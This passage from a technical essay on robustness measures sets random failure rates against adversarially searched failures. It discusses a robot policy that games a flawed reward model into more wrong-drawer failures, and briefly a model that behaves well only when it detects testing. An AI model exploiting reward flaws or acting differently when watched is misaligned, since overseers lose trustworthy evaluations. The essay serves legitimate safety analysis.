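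In these runs, anyone who measured the true score would at least notice a problem when it fell. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the rates of success and of a particular failure rise together. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and a reward model called Robometer scored its attempts from camera images. Before training, Robometer looked accurate, scoring a random success above a random failure 85.0% of the time. But when the failure was opening the wrong drawer, this figure was only 53.9%, little better than chance.

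The weakness is hard to see in the overall figure because that figure is a weighted average, and wrong-drawer attempts made up only 17% of the failures. In the other 83%, the robot mostly achieved little, and Robometer ranked successes above these failures about 91% of the time.

Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When Luo and colleagues trained on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, which is within the margin of error. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures occurred in 8.3% of trials before this training, 24.2% after training against Robometer, and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

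One could have predicted this from averages over the untrained robot's attempts, but not from its overall accuracy. When training penalizes moving too far from the starting behavior, the best possible policy multiplies each attempt's original probability by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Under mild optimization, a type of outcome therefore becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average for all attempts. On a scale from 0 to 1, wrong-drawer attempts averaged 0.61, successes 0.64 and all attempts 0.32, so both wrong-drawer failures and successes could become more common at the expense of attempts that achieved little.

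Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict the outcome of nine studies, seven of them before training, and all nine predictions held. In one arrangement of a task with two cubes, the share of attempts in which the robot stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%, as predicted. In two other arrangements, the rule predicted no increase and the failure disappeared. The method requires researchers to know which failure to look for and to see it in the initial sample, as they did with wrong-drawer failures, which made up 14% of attempts. It could not have flagged the kinds of answer that Bukharin and colleagues found if none of the sampled answers were of those kinds.

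### When average evidence limits the worst case

A low failure rate μ in testing gives useful protection if selection can make any input at most C times as likely as it was in testing, because the failure rate after selection is then at most Cμ. Choosing one of k random outputs, by any rule, gives C = k. If a reward model badly overrates one answer in a million, picking the highest-scoring of 100 random answers selects an overrated one at most once in 10,000 times. With a million answers to choose from, there is a 63% chance that at least one is badly overrated.

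The penalty in Luo and colleagues' formula also limits C. For scores between 0 and 1, the best possible policy multiplies any output's probability by at most e^(1/β). At β = 0.2 this factor is 148, so a one-in-a-million failure stays below about 1.5 in 10,000. At β = 0.05 the factor is 485 million, which makes the bound useless. No such limit applies to an attacker who can submit an exact image of their choice.

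If there are only finitely many possible inputs, a small enough μ excludes failures altogether. Wu and Hilton suggest this kind of reasoning for a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. Testers could use a wide distribution that gives some probability to every input the model might receive in use, and then estimate the chance of catastrophic behavior. If the inputs are strings of 30 tokens drawn uniformly from the 48,262 in Wu and Hilton's models, each string has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴⁰, so only a failure rate below that would rule out every failing string.

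As earlier sections showed for images, a low μ implies that the nearest error is far away if the correctly classified region is convex, if the boundary is nearly flat, or if randomized smoothing replaces the classifier with a majority vote over its predictions on noisy copies of the input.

Knowing that errors come in regions of a certain size is little help in inferring searched-for failures from average behavior. Noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a probability below 10⁻¹⁶⁰⁰ of landing in a ball of errors with a radius of 10σ, wherever the ball lies, so no test based on that noise would detect it.

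### Which measure suits a safety claim

Researchers who favor random risk argue that perfect robustness is usually out of reach and often unnecessary. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that recognizes objects in a self-driving car's path. It will almost certainly make some errors, and the manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe enough to use. The distance to the nearest error is a poor guide to how common errors are. *PRBench*, a comparison of training methods by Zhang and colleagues, likewise calls probabilistic robustness more practical, because many applications only need to keep the risk below an acceptable level.

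Attack results can be a poor guide to how often random noise causes errors. If a CIFAR-10 image lies at distance r from a flat decision boundary, an attack of length 2r succeeds easily, but Gaussian noise of the same typical length causes an error less than once in 10¹⁶⁰ draws.

Attack success can also fail to distinguish between networks. Rossolini ran the same 20-step PGD attack on four ImageNet classifiers, with a maximum-norm limit of 4/255, and it succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for each. But the networks differed clearly under the slightly tilted noise described earlier. With directions from Rossolini's own attack, the error rate was 4.5% for a vision transformer (ViT-B), 7.2% for WideResNet-101, 10.6% for ResNet-50 and 14.8% for VGG-16.

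Jones and colleagues add that optimization can find failures too rare to occur in use, and can miss others if it searches in the wrong place or stops too early.

The case for searching for failures is that deployed systems rarely receive inputs drawn from the test distribution. Wu and Hilton point out that an attacker can make a rare input common, and that some failures would be unacceptable even once. Webb and colleagues accept part of this, writing that if there is an effective adversary, the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are, and their method may fail to find it. The work on reward models extends the argument to systems that nobody is attacking, because training against a score favors outputs whose scores are too high.

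Random risk also depends on the type of noise, even without an adversary. Ford and colleagues' noise-trained ImageNet network lost most of its accuracy on noisy photographs once they were stored as JPEG files. A precisely measured failure rate under one kind of noise may be a poor predictor of the failure rate under the kind a camera produces.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly have different uses in mind. For a classifier whose inputs vary by chance, the failure rate under realistic variation is the better measure, and a successful attack alone is not a reason to reject the system. For a spam filter, content filter or reward model, someone or something selects inputs based on the system's output, so a low failure rate under random variation is not enough. The hard cases are systems that move from the first group to the second, such as a model built to grade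 sampled answers that a developer later uses to train another model.
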